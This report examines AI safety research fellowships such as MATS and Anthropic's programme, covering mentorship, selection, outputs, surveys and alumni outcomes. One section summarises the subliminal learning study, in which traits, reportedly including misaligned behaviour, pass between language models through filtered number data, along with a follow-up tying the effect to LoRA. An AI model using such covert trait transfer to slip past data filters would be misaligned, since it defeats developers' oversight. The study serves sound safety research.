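According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, mentors propose most of the projects in the Anthropic stream, though fellows can pitch their own. The mentor who pitched the project serves as primary mentor and makes the main decisions at key milestones, and other mentors can join as co-mentors. Fellows can start quickly because an experienced researcher has already judged the question worth studying, but a fellow who comes to doubt the idea has to persuade the mentor who proposed it.

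Fellows in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* chose their own topics, and research managers helped them decide which project and format would be most valuable. The fellows had more freedom than those in the Anthropic stream, but they spent two weeks exploring the field, which left less time to recover from a poor choice.

At LASR Labs, a team works on each project. Its members can divide up the experiments and the writing, which helps them finish a paper before the programme ends. Each participant has less control over the project, since changing direction means convincing the whole team as well as the supervisor.

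When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 fellows, about a quarter reported complete control over their research direction, and another quarter had picked one from a list or been assigned one. The other half had an arrangement somewhere in between. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors in the next cohort most often shaped a fellow's project without dictating it.

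### An ordinary week

The median fellow in that winter cohort got two hours a week of their mentor's time, including messages and meetings. The average was three hours because some mentors gave much more. One group of mentors at New York University told applicants to expect a weekly one-hour meeting for each project, occasional individual meetings, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages, typically within 48 hours.

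About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the other half had mentors who also discussed implementation details.

The meeting with the research manager is shorter. In *About my Job*, Cameron, a research manager at MATS in London in 2025, describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes. Cameron and the fellow discussed the fellow's progress and well-being, looked for weaknesses in planned experiments, and set goals for the next week. Cameron also helped fellows work out what they needed to ask their mentor. Follow-up took roughly another hour per fellow, unevenly spread, and included comments on drafts and help with grant and job applications. Cameron mostly worked with fellows on the extension, so the main programme in Berkeley may differ.

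Fellows may post short progress notes between meetings, and research managers can write summaries of their own meetings for the mentor. In the Anthropic stream, some teams also hold daily standups (brief progress meetings) without a mentor. GovAI organises work-in-progress meetings where fellows comment on each other's research.

A fellow who meets with a mentor for two hours a week and a research manager for half an hour spends about 6% of a 40-hour week in those meetings. Fellows therefore spend most of their time working alone or with peers, so the office and cohort matter too. Of the winter 2023–24 MATS fellows, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and half of the rest named their peers.

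### Why fellows need someone other than their mentor

MATS considers a mentor's endorsement when deciding who gets an extension, and outside funders may also ask for the mentor's opinion. A fellow who is stuck, burnt out or unhappy with the project therefore has a reason to hide it from the mentor. MATS introduced support staff partly because of this.

At first, support staff kept what fellows told them strictly confidential from mentors. This protected fellows but made some problems harder to fix. Staff didn't usually meet mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different support staff, so a problem affecting the whole stream could look like two unrelated complaints.

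In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. The staff member asked about their progress, main bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS made this kind of research management its main form of support the following winter.

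Research managers are now less separate from mentors than the original support staff were. MATS planned to share information with mentors only with the fellow's consent, and Cameron says that summarising meeting notes includes removing anything sensitive. One winter mentor said the reports revealed small problems and dissatisfaction that they would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Another switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback passed on by the research manager. These benefits depend on fellows trusting the manager's judgement about what to pass on. Fellows can also go to a community manager about conflicts and mental health problems.

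A reader of the summer 2023 retrospective suggested giving mentors anonymised figures on how often fellows have problems such as depression. Mentors would then know to expect these problems without learning who had them. This seems useful for a large cohort, but in a stream of two or three people the figures could still identify someone.

It is harder to tell how much research managers improve the research itself. Winter fellows estimated that research management helped them accomplish a median of 10% more and an average of 14% more. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, later gave an average of 18%. He pointed out that at that rate, a manager with six fellows adds about one extra fellow's work (6 × 18% = 108%). Filan calls this plausible but not obvious, and his caution is warranted because fellows have to guess how they would have done without a manager.

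Of the MATS winter mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. MATS said this would be a key factor in future hiring. Its *Research Manager* (2026) advert asks for two to five years of experience across fields that include research, people management and mentoring. An applicant could meet this requirement without having done much research, so a research manager may not be able to replace an absent mentor.

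### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS turned away hardly any prospective mentors in summer 2023, but had to be much more selective by winter 2024–25. That winter, 87 prospective mentors applied, and together they expected to take 223 fellows. MATS expected to have 80 places, enough to meet only 36% of the demand.

MATS first chose advisors to judge the applications. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. Most advisors concentrated on applicants in their own research area. The median applicant got ratings from four advisors, and all but one got at least three ratings. That applicant had applied late and had a single reviewer.

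The process then had two parts:

1. MATS averaged the ratings, taking into account how confident each advisor was and any conflicts of interest. Besides applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, it accepted some of those between 5 and 7, partly to counter biases that its advisors might share. In neglected areas it gave special attention to ratings from specialists, and for borderline cases it read the advisors' notes.
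2. MATS divided the places among the accepted mentors using the advisors' ratings and their recommendations on how many fellows each mentor should have. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their research managers and former fellows.

MATS set the cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so a score below 7 didn't necessarily mean that someone would be a poor mentor. With so few ratings per person, the average could also depend heavily on one advisor. For example, an applicant rated 8, 7 and 6 would average 7. If the last advisor had given 5 instead, the average would have been 6.7, and acceptance would have depended on whether MATS wanted more of the applicant's kind of research. Using notes and confidence levels was a sensible way to reduce this problem.

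According to an earlier account of the allocation, MATS executives compared the value of one more place for each mentor in winter 2023–24, so MATS doesn't give every mentor the same number of fellows. An experienced mentor's fourth fellow might be worth more than a newcomer's first, but the newcomer's first might be worth more than the experienced mentor's eighth.

After winter 2023–24, MATS decided it wanted less interpretability research and more work on evaluations, oversight and control. In line with this, in winter 2024–25 it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied and relatively many from those other areas. The advisors may have had the same priorities, so this doesn't prove that MATS overruled them.

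One reader objected that MATS described its advisors only in aggregate, for example by field and type of employer. The reader thought this told people very little and that naming the advisors would make them accountable. MATS had said it couldn't reveal what a particular advisor thought of a particular applicant. It could publish the names without the ratings, though in a small research area an applicant might still guess who had rated them. On balance, the reader has a good point, since these 12 advisors influenced which research 80 fellows would do.

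MATS still uses advisors and now also has a selection committee. According to MATS's September 2026 job advert, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, the programme manager will judge returning mentors partly on how fellows rated them, how engaged they were, and the fellows' research and career outcomes. MATS leadership has to approve the allocation of places. The manager will also help reallocate places when mentors' plans change or MATS has less money, housing or office space than expected.

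### What fellows and mentors thought

MATS published detailed survey results for two early cohorts. The summer 2023 programme had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. The following winter's programme had 63 fellows and either 20 or 23 mentors (Rocket and colleagues give both numbers).

| Average score out of 10 | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows' rating of their mentors | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Fellows' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 | 9.2 |
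| Fellows' likelihood of recommending the support staff or research managers | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Mentors' support for their fellows continuing in research | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Response rates were high in winter, when 56 fellows completed the final survey and 61 answered a question about how much different parts of the programme had contributed. Mentors assessed 56 fellows. MATS reports the size of the summer cohort but not how many fellows rated their mentors.

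Winter mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.2 on average. One mentor gave a 2, which MATS attributed to circumstances unrelated to the programme's quality. If between 15 and 20 mentors answered, excluding that score would raise the average to about 8.5 or 8.6.

An average mentor rating of 8 can overstate how strongly mentors support fellows continuing their research. MATS reported that mentors had given 94% of summer fellows at least 7 on this question, and a reader replied that people often treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores. MATS then said that 46% had received a 9 or 10. Counting only 9s and 10s as positive is probably too strict, because a mentor in the same discussion had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about.

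Fellows in both cohorts gave their mentors good but not exceptional scores, and were more enthusiastic about MATS as a whole. Many were hoping for an extension or a recommendation, which may have discouraged criticism.

In January 2026, MATS reported an average rating of 9.4 and a median of 10 for "the experience" of its latest programme. The rating wasn't for mentoring specifically and MATS gave no sample size, so it can't show whether mentoring has improved since the earlier surveys.

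### When mentorship goes wrong

Some mentors are too busy or too distant. One winter fellow said their mentor knew the project only at a high level, and that most of the useful advice came from another fellow, the research manager and the rest of the cohort. Another had a remote mentor who met them for 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end and offered little help with the work. These are individual complaints, but mentors commonly have an incentive to limit the time they give fellows. In a survey that winter, 95% of mentors said an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects.

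Research managers can warn a remote mentor that a fellow is struggling, and co-mentors can give advice when the primary mentor is busy. MATS also collects engagement data, which it could use to decide not to invite an absent mentor back. These measures don't give the current fellow more of the mentor's time. Mentors can also withdraw before a programme begins. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions, three streams withdrew before or during selection for summer 2026.

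Poor matches happen partly because applicants don't know enough about how mentors work. After summer 2023, MATS added a "Personal fit" section to mentors' descriptions so that applicants could avoid someone who was too hands-on or hands-off for them. In the next cohort, a fellow still realised too late that one mentor only wanted them to write code without asking about the larger purpose.

Fellows learn more from a trial period than from a description. One London mentor at MATS discusses several projects with each fellow and gives them time to work on each one before they choose. Switching streams after the programme has started is more disruptive, but better than staying with the wrong mentor throughout.

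For summer 2026, 108 people accepted places at MATS. Of these, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice, according to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, another part of the admissions analysis. Another 24 joined a lower-ranked stream, and 18 joined one they hadn't listed, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Many applicants know a mentor only from a web page and some papers, so a fourth choice could still turn out well.

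Projects can also be too large for the time available. Far fewer winter mentors than expected found that MATS had advanced their research agenda. Rocket and colleagues think this was mainly because first-time mentors expected more than a ten-week programme could deliver. Weekly goals and a written plan make it easier to notice early that a project is too large, and an extension gives fellows more time to finish. Cameron warns that giving a fellow plenty of support but too little criticism at the start can lead to uninformative experiments. A research manager may therefore help more by questioning an ambitious plan early than by encouraging the fellow to work harder later.

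Credit for the work matters because more than 60% of winter fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety when the programme ended. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. But a fellow's paper may involve a mentor who supplied the idea, several co-mentors, and teammates who ran some of the experiments. Research managers occasionally become co-authors, as Filan did on one paper.

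A programme can settle part of the authorship question by aiming for first or joint first authorship for each fellow, as Anthropic did in its pilot. Joint first authorship works well when two people contributed equally, but it doesn't settle who contributed enough to qualify. Research managers can help with disputes, and one winter fellow credited theirs with resolving major problems in a group. It is still safer to agree at the start on who will be an author, the order of names, and what happens if someone leaves before the paper is finished.

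## What are fellows expected to produce?

Most programmes hope that fellows will finish a paper, report or tool that other people can use, but some require much less. MATS requires a plan and a presentation in the first three months and leaves most papers for later. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. MATS reports total papers and citations rather than how many of its fellows have published.

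### Outputs by programme

| Programme | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 12-week programme | Research plan or proposal, then a poster | Required |
| LASR Labs | Team paper, submitted or posted as a preprint | Aim of the programme |
| Pivotal | Paper or policy brief | Typical result |
| GovAI, research track | Report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post | Fellow chooses the format |
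| PIBBSS, six-week residency | Research proposal | Aim of the programme |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Public output, such as a paper | Aim of the programme |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset | Expected by the end |
| MATS Residency | Package of evidence after each research block | Required |

A programme can reasonably require every fellow to write a plan, since a plan can be good even if the experiments later fail. According to an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project itself "may result in a paper submission or blog post".

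Technical fellows often produce software as well as papers. At Anthropic, fellows developed a way to trace some of the steps a language model takes internally to produce an output, and released it as open source. Other researchers can draw these steps as a graph, change values inside the model and see whether its output changes as they predicted. Other Anthropic fellows built AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that move digital money automatically.

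On the governance side, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers 36 fellows who took part from January to April. Some moved into new subjects, while others extended their earlier work. Fellows who extend earlier work have a better chance of finishing a journal article in three months. A newcomer to a subject may do better to write a short policy memo, which will probably never be cited but can be more useful to an official than an article.

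ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes two very different projects. Eugene Kim worked on FHA Bench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) for non-compliance with the Fair Housing Act, a US law against housing discrimination. Chris Leong used the fellowship to continue work he had pursued at AI Safety Camp, on an argument for building "wise AI advisors".

The output can also be a new organisation. Mentors in the founders' track at MATS include people who have started or now run organisations. Twelve weeks is enough to write a plan and perhaps run a pilot, but the organisation's value will depend on what it does over the following years.

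### The two graded assignments at MATS

In winter 2023–24, MATS graded both of its compulsory assignments. Rocket and colleagues give the marking schemes and the scores.

| | Research plan | Symposium talk |
|---|---|---|
| Due | Halfway through the ten-week programme | At the end |
| Format | Written document | Ten-minute talk |
| Graders | Ten MATS alumni | Members of the audience, about 15 per talk on average |
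| Marks available | 20 for the threat, 40 for the theory of change, 40 for planned activities and outputs | 50 for what the fellow did, 30 for why, 20 for style |
| Typical score | 76 out of 100 | 86 out of 100 |

A theory of change explains how a piece of work would lead to the result its author wants, in this case a lower risk from AI. The theory of change and the description of the threat together accounted for 60% of the marks for the plan. A fellow with a convincing argument but no results could therefore get full marks.

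The talks may have scored higher because the graders were more lenient. The audience included other fellows and MATS staff, many of whom knew the speaker, and one talk received only four evaluations. The scores were useful feedback for speakers but are weak evidence of how good the research was.

The research plan was also practice for a grant application, and many fellows reused parts of theirs when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue. The fund supported 30 of the 42 who applied. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. MATS attributes this change to the plan and its grant-writing workshops. Ten weeks of project work would probably have made fellows more confident too, so it's hard to say how much the plan contributed.

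In summer 2026, MATS still had two milestones, but a poster had replaced the talk, possibly because of the cohort's size. Ten-minute talks by all 63 winter fellows would have taken ten and a half hours, and MATS spread its symposium over two days. Talks by the 120 fellows planned for summer would have taken 20 hours, whereas many people can present posters at the same time.

### How many fellows publish?

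Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 people who have taken part in its programme since early 2025 have published work from their fellowship.

The rate was apparently higher in earlier cohorts. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that more than 80% of those fellows produced papers or other public technical work. Later fellows may not have been less productive, since they have had less time to finish and the 80% figure may include work that Anthropic doesn't count as publications. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting what share of each cohort had published a year after the programme ended.

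MATS reports that it has supported more than 630 researchers, who have co-authored over 220 papers with over 19,000 citations. That is about one paper for every three researchers, but the share who have published could be much higher or lower than a third. For example, it would be about 70% if each paper had two MATS authors and nobody wrote more than one, but about 16% if 100 people had written all the papers. The total may also include papers that alumni wrote later in other jobs.

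Citations are even less informative about the typical fellow, because a few papers usually collect a large share of them. MATS gives slightly lower totals on its home page: 215 publications and 17,000 citations, an average of 79 per publication, with an h-index of 59. This means that 59 publications have at least 59 citations each, and the other 156 have at most 59 each. The median publication therefore has at most 59 citations, well below the average, and could have far fewer.

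Citation totals also keep rising after fellows leave. An earlier announcement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, gives more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. In the latest totals, the number of papers is a little under 50% higher, and the number of citations is about 2.6 times as high. Some of the added citations are to old papers and would have accumulated even if the newest fellows had published nothing.

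Halfway through the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, mentors assessed 56 fellows. They thought that 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to, and that nine could found a new research organisation. The mentors had chosen the fellows themselves, so these predictions may have been optimistic, but MATS could now check how many came true.

### The subliminal learning study

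One of the best-known projects by Anthropic's fellows is on subliminal learning, which is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues published the study in 2025. The experiment works like this:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
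2. They discard any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and count how often it names the teacher's favourite.

The student model often picked up the preference, although its training data contained only numbers. According to Anthropic, misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering. The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. This matters in practice because developers often train models on text written by other models, and checking that text for harmful content might not be enough.

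Other researchers soon tried to explain the effect. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is much more fragile than it had seemed. They studied LoRA, a training method that needs relatively little computing power because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex this addition can be. The researchers trained students at many different ranks, with 10,000 lists of numbers in each training set, and then asked them 50 questions 100 times each.

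Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. In one set of experiments on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training, 9.1% did at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

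The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before each question. One group of student models was trained with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, 97.9% of their answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same prompt, but only 0.9% did when the researchers switched to Qwen's usual prompt.

Nief and colleagues confirmed the effect and found it for some animals where the original study had not. But their results make it less likely that a trait would spread unnoticed between models in ordinary use, where prompts vary. They couldn't settle the question for OpenAI's models, on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

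This fellowship project was productive because it gave other researchers a surprising result they could test. It also illustrates another problem with citation totals, which include citations from papers that dispute a finding as well as from those that support it.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which grew out of Lifland and Dean's work with Kokotajlo at Astra, is a scenario. This kind of output describes one way events could unfold, in enough detail for readers to dispute particular steps. Readers can't repeat an experiment to check it, so they have to judge its assumptions and compare its predictions with what happens.

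Constellation uses this example to advertise Astra, and the finished scenario probably includes a lot of work done after the fellowship, so it is safer to credit Astra with bringing the team together than with the whole result. But forming that team may have been more valuable than a minor paper finished on time, and a count of publications at the end of the programme would have missed it.

### What subjects do the projects cover?

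Nearly every fellow in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort had to give a talk, so these talks are a better guide to what most fellows work on than exceptional work such as subliminal learning and *AI 2027*. According to Rocket and colleagues, 52% of the talks were about interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model, accounted for 37% of all talks. After this cohort, MATS decided to shift its choice of mentors towards other areas.

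Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, from December 2026, covers more programmes. Garg wanted to see which subjects the field was training new researchers in, so he collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with one or more research themes.

The survey is a sensible way to see what programmes offer, but it can't show what fellows finish. A project may change completely in its first few weeks, and some listed projects may never find a fellow. One MATS stream can contain several projects, so a simple count gives too little weight to large streams. The survey probably also understates how much governance research fellows do, because GovAI and ERA are not among its four programmes. Many projects fit more than one theme, and another person might label them differently.

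### Does a three-month programme favour quick projects?

Critics could object that a short fellowship pushes people towards small experiments that quickly lead to a paper. A theoretical question may need months of reading before anyone knows whether it has an answer, and a fellow who spends three months on it may have nothing to show an employer.

After the summer 2023 MATS programme, more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career than at the start. In the following winter cohort, fewer did by the end. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows had concentrated more deliberately on publishable projects, instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish. MATS treats this as an improvement, and for fellows who needed a paper it probably was. But if some of them gave up a more important question to get one, their research was less valuable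 as a result. The two cohorts had different fellows and mentors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

MATS created the Residency for problems that "take years, not weeks". In a 12-week fellowship, a fellow could at best make progress on one part of such a problem.

Fellows don't have to produce a paper in the first three months. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for an extension, and expected them to turn their projects into publications during it. They didn't need a finished result to qualify. The extension ran from April 1 to July 19, so fellows who completed both phases had about six months for research. Current extensions are longer, and in the Anthropic stream at MATS the extra time usually leads to a paper.

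Fellows can also write a workshop paper, a short paper for a smaller meeting attached to a conference. Workshops often accept preliminary results, so a fellow can get comments and a CV entry before the project is complete. The fellow still needs some result by the deadline, so this option helps more with slow experiments than with slow theoretical work.

Slow research can also produce useful work in stages. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment and mentored that winter, said MATS had led to several valuable forum posts and the hiring of a researcher for her agenda. Another mentor thought becoming a good researcher takes many hours of practice, "even if some of these hours go into projects that fail".

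The objection therefore applies more to programmes that aim for a finished paper in about three months, such as LASR Labs, than to MATS, where most fellows continue after the first 12 weeks. Even at MATS, a fellow with a difficult theoretical question needs a mentor who will endorse an extension based on the reasoning so far. Applicants can ask mentors whether they have done this for earlier fellows, and what those fellows had produced by the end of the 12 weeks.

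## Where do fellows go afterwards, and how much is due to the fellowship?

About 80% of alumni from the best-known fellowships seem to work in AI safety. Nobody knows how many of them would have done so anyway, because none of the 17 programmes in a 2026 audit had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

### What the programmes report

While recruiting in autumn 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The cut-off left out people who had just finished or were still on an extension. MATS gave the same figure for alumni in general in its summer 2026 announcement, and again after the total had passed 500 researchers. Either the rate has barely changed or MATS has been reusing an older count. MATS also reports that about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams, more than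 30 in all.

| Programme and date | Figure | Who is included | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2025 | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
| Astra, call for the January 2026 cohort | Over 80% | First cohort | Working full-time in an AI safety role |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Over 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full-time |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

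Constellation doesn't give the size of Astra's first cohort or explain how it counted. In a separate announcement, it wrote that 80% had "landed" full-time roles after Astra, a figure that could include people who have since left the field.

Anthropic's figures cover only its own hires. Anthropic says many more fellows went on to full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. It used the first cohort's figure when recruiting for May and July 2026, but that figure dates back at least to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*, a news item from December 11, 2025. Anthropic had planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people, and at that size a single hire would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The later figure is slightly lower but covers far more people. If it includes all of the more than 200 participants, Anthropic has hired at least 70 of them.

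In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) names three former Research Scholars to whom it offered more permanent posts as Research Fellows.

The best check from outside the programmes is Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Clay found about 80% of alumni still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. But Clay relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about what counted as safety work, and describes the result as only a rough indication. The profiles came from LinkedIn and probably cover a third to a half of all alumni. People who have moved to unrelated jobs have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, so the true share could well be lower.

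### What the 2024 survey can show

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% isn't an employment rate, because independent researchers may depend on short grants or their savings.

Only 46% of alumni answered, according to Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who audited talent programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. If there were 72 respondents among about 157 alumni, which fits the published percentages, about 56 respondents worked on alignment (0.78 × 72) and 85 alumni didn't answer (157 − 72). The share among all alumni then depends on what those 85 people were doing:

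| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Calculation | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 ÷ 157 | 36% |
| Half | (56 + 42.5) ÷ 157 | 63% |
| The same as among respondents | | 78% |
| All | (56 + 85) ÷ 157 | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but 78% is probably somewhat too high, because alumni who have left the field are harder to reach and less likely to care about a survey from their old programme. MATS could narrow the range considerably by looking up the 85 people online.

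### What alumni credited in 2025

MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. If it invited all of the 446 fellows it reported a few months later, 28% replied. MATS (2026), another part of the unsigned admissions analysis, covers 106 of the respondents in its breakdown by cohort and lists the ways respondents thought the programme had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
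|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analyst writes that alumni mainly named connections and a stronger CV, and named skills less often. But skills are the most common single answer in the table. The analyst's reading holds only if the CV, connections and references are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. Some people must have given more than one answer, since the six rows add up to 126.

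Better skills can improve an alumnus's research in any job, but a stronger CV or a reference may mainly help them beat another applicant. That is good for the alumnus but adds little to the field if the other applicant was just as capable.

The survey's employment figures probably contain an error. By cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents are listed at an AI safety organisation and 50% to 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Across the 106 respondents, that is about 101 at safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to be in both categories. The analyst may have counted Anthropic as both, which could explain some of the overlap. But all 18 respondents from one 2025 cohort are listed at frontier labs, which is hard to believe when most MATS fellows go into an extension. The analyst's summary also gives the share at safety organisations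 as "50–80%+", which doesn't match the table.

### What would have happened without the fellowship?

Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows later work in AI safety. The placement rate is 80% however many of them would have found such work without the programme. If 70 would have, the programme brought 10 people into the field. If only 20 would have, it brought in 60.

Thomas-Walters adds that a fellowship enlarges the field only if the employer wouldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good, which placement figures don't measure. Finding this out means asking employers, for example, whom they would have chosen if the fellow hadn't applied. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found that comes close to doing this is 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and reports 15 cases where an employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

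In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (The identical figure for alumni working on alignment comes from a different question.) Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, since someone could answer "possibly" even if the paper would probably have been published anyway. Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

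People find it hard to say what they would have done without a fellowship, but some give careful answers. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, thinks its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding, because such motivated people are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The programme's apparent effect on their careers may therefore reflect good selection. This concern is fair, but the survey answer is ambiguous, because someone might be willing to work unpaid if they saw no other way to get a good mentor.

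Kidd makes this second argument for MATS. In an older comment, he wrote that many rejected applicants were proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. He argued that without such programmes, junior researchers would have to apply for money, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He replied to Thomas-Walters that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that the best of them would presumably take a full-time job if they could get one.

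If MATS aims to get people into the field sooner, it should measure how much sooner they enter. Bringing someone in a year early adds about a year of work, while bringing in someone who would never have come can add a whole career. Yet each counts the same in the percentage of alumni working in the field. Thomas-Walters suggests recording how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first role.

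### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

Programmes already have most of what they need for a better comparison. They score their applicants, turn most of them away and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, which uses the fact that people just above and just below an admissions cut-off are usually very similar. It would work like this:

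1. The programme retrieves the scores from an old admissions round and the cut-off it used.
2. Researchers find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. They can get much of this from LinkedIn and published papers, without a survey.
3. They estimate how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the cut-off.
4. They measure the jump at the cut-off, which is the estimated effect of being admitted.

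The design needs many applicants near the cut-off, so Thomas-Walters proposes pooling several programmes. A simpler version compares everyone admitted with the best rejected applicants. The programme should keep individuals anonymous and either get consent from past applicants or document a legitimate reason for using their data.

MATS would have to use the simpler version, since mentors make the final choice and often prefer an applicant with a lower score. For summer 2026, it could compare the 126 people who got offers with the 63 waitlisted applicants whom mentors had ranked. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were later working in AI safety, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. An effect of 10 points would be too small to distinguish from chance in one cohort. Some people on the waiting list may have got in later, which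 would shrink the comparison group.

Many near-misses will join another fellowship. The successful MATS applicant whom Astra had rejected, for example, would have counted as a near-miss in a study of Astra. Comparing fellows with near-misses therefore measures how much more a programme helps than the applicant's next best option. It could find a small effect for each programme even if fellowships as a whole made a large difference.

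A reader from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that the comparison would miss the people who matter most. The reader roughly estimated that the top three participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and said those three would rarely be near the cut-off. When a different reader raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. This is plausible, but the comparison can't test it. The comparison is better suited to deciding whether to add ten places than whether a programme should exist.

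Another reader suggested choosing one round of fellows by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that weaker fellows would waste mentors' time, and that important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants. A programme that ran such a study itself could still withhold a bad result, so it should publish its definitions and planned analysis before looking at the outcomes.

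According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but hasn't published them. He thinks Coefficient Giving's staff may be better placed to judge that impact than an independent evaluator without expertise in AI safety. But applicants and other donors can't check these investigations, and Coefficient Giving would be assessing its own grants.

### What does one extra researcher cost?

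AI Safety Camp is the only programme in the audit that commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. The consultancy Arb Research did the assessment. The main evaluator had no connection with the camp, though a colleague had taken part in early editions. While trying to raise money for another edition, the camp reported a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher per $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

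The camp's budget has ranged from $60,000 to $300,000 a year, so Arb's estimate of the cost per new researcher would mean between 2 and 25 new researchers a year. But Arb had no comparison group, and it warns that participants were already interested in AI safety and may not have needed the camp. The estimate is therefore closer to the cost per participant who became a researcher than to the cost per participant who became one because of the camp.

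For any fellowship, the cost of an additional researcher is:

Cost per fellow ÷ (share of fellows in the field afterwards − share who would have been there anyway)

A rough estimate puts the cost of MATS at $45,000 per fellow in 2023–24. Assuming 80% of fellows end up in the field, each extra researcher costs about $112,000 if 40% of all fellows would have been there anyway, and $450,000 if 70% would have. This unknown share therefore affects the result far more than any plausible error in the budget. The calculation also leaves out fellows who would have entered the field anyway but whom the fellowship helps to arrive sooner or do better research.

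The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, commissioned more elaborate models that estimate benefits in quality-adjusted research years. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers an undergraduate course, a university student group, undergraduate research stipends and the Atlas Fellowship, a rationality programme with some AI safety content. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition, a social event and a workshop.

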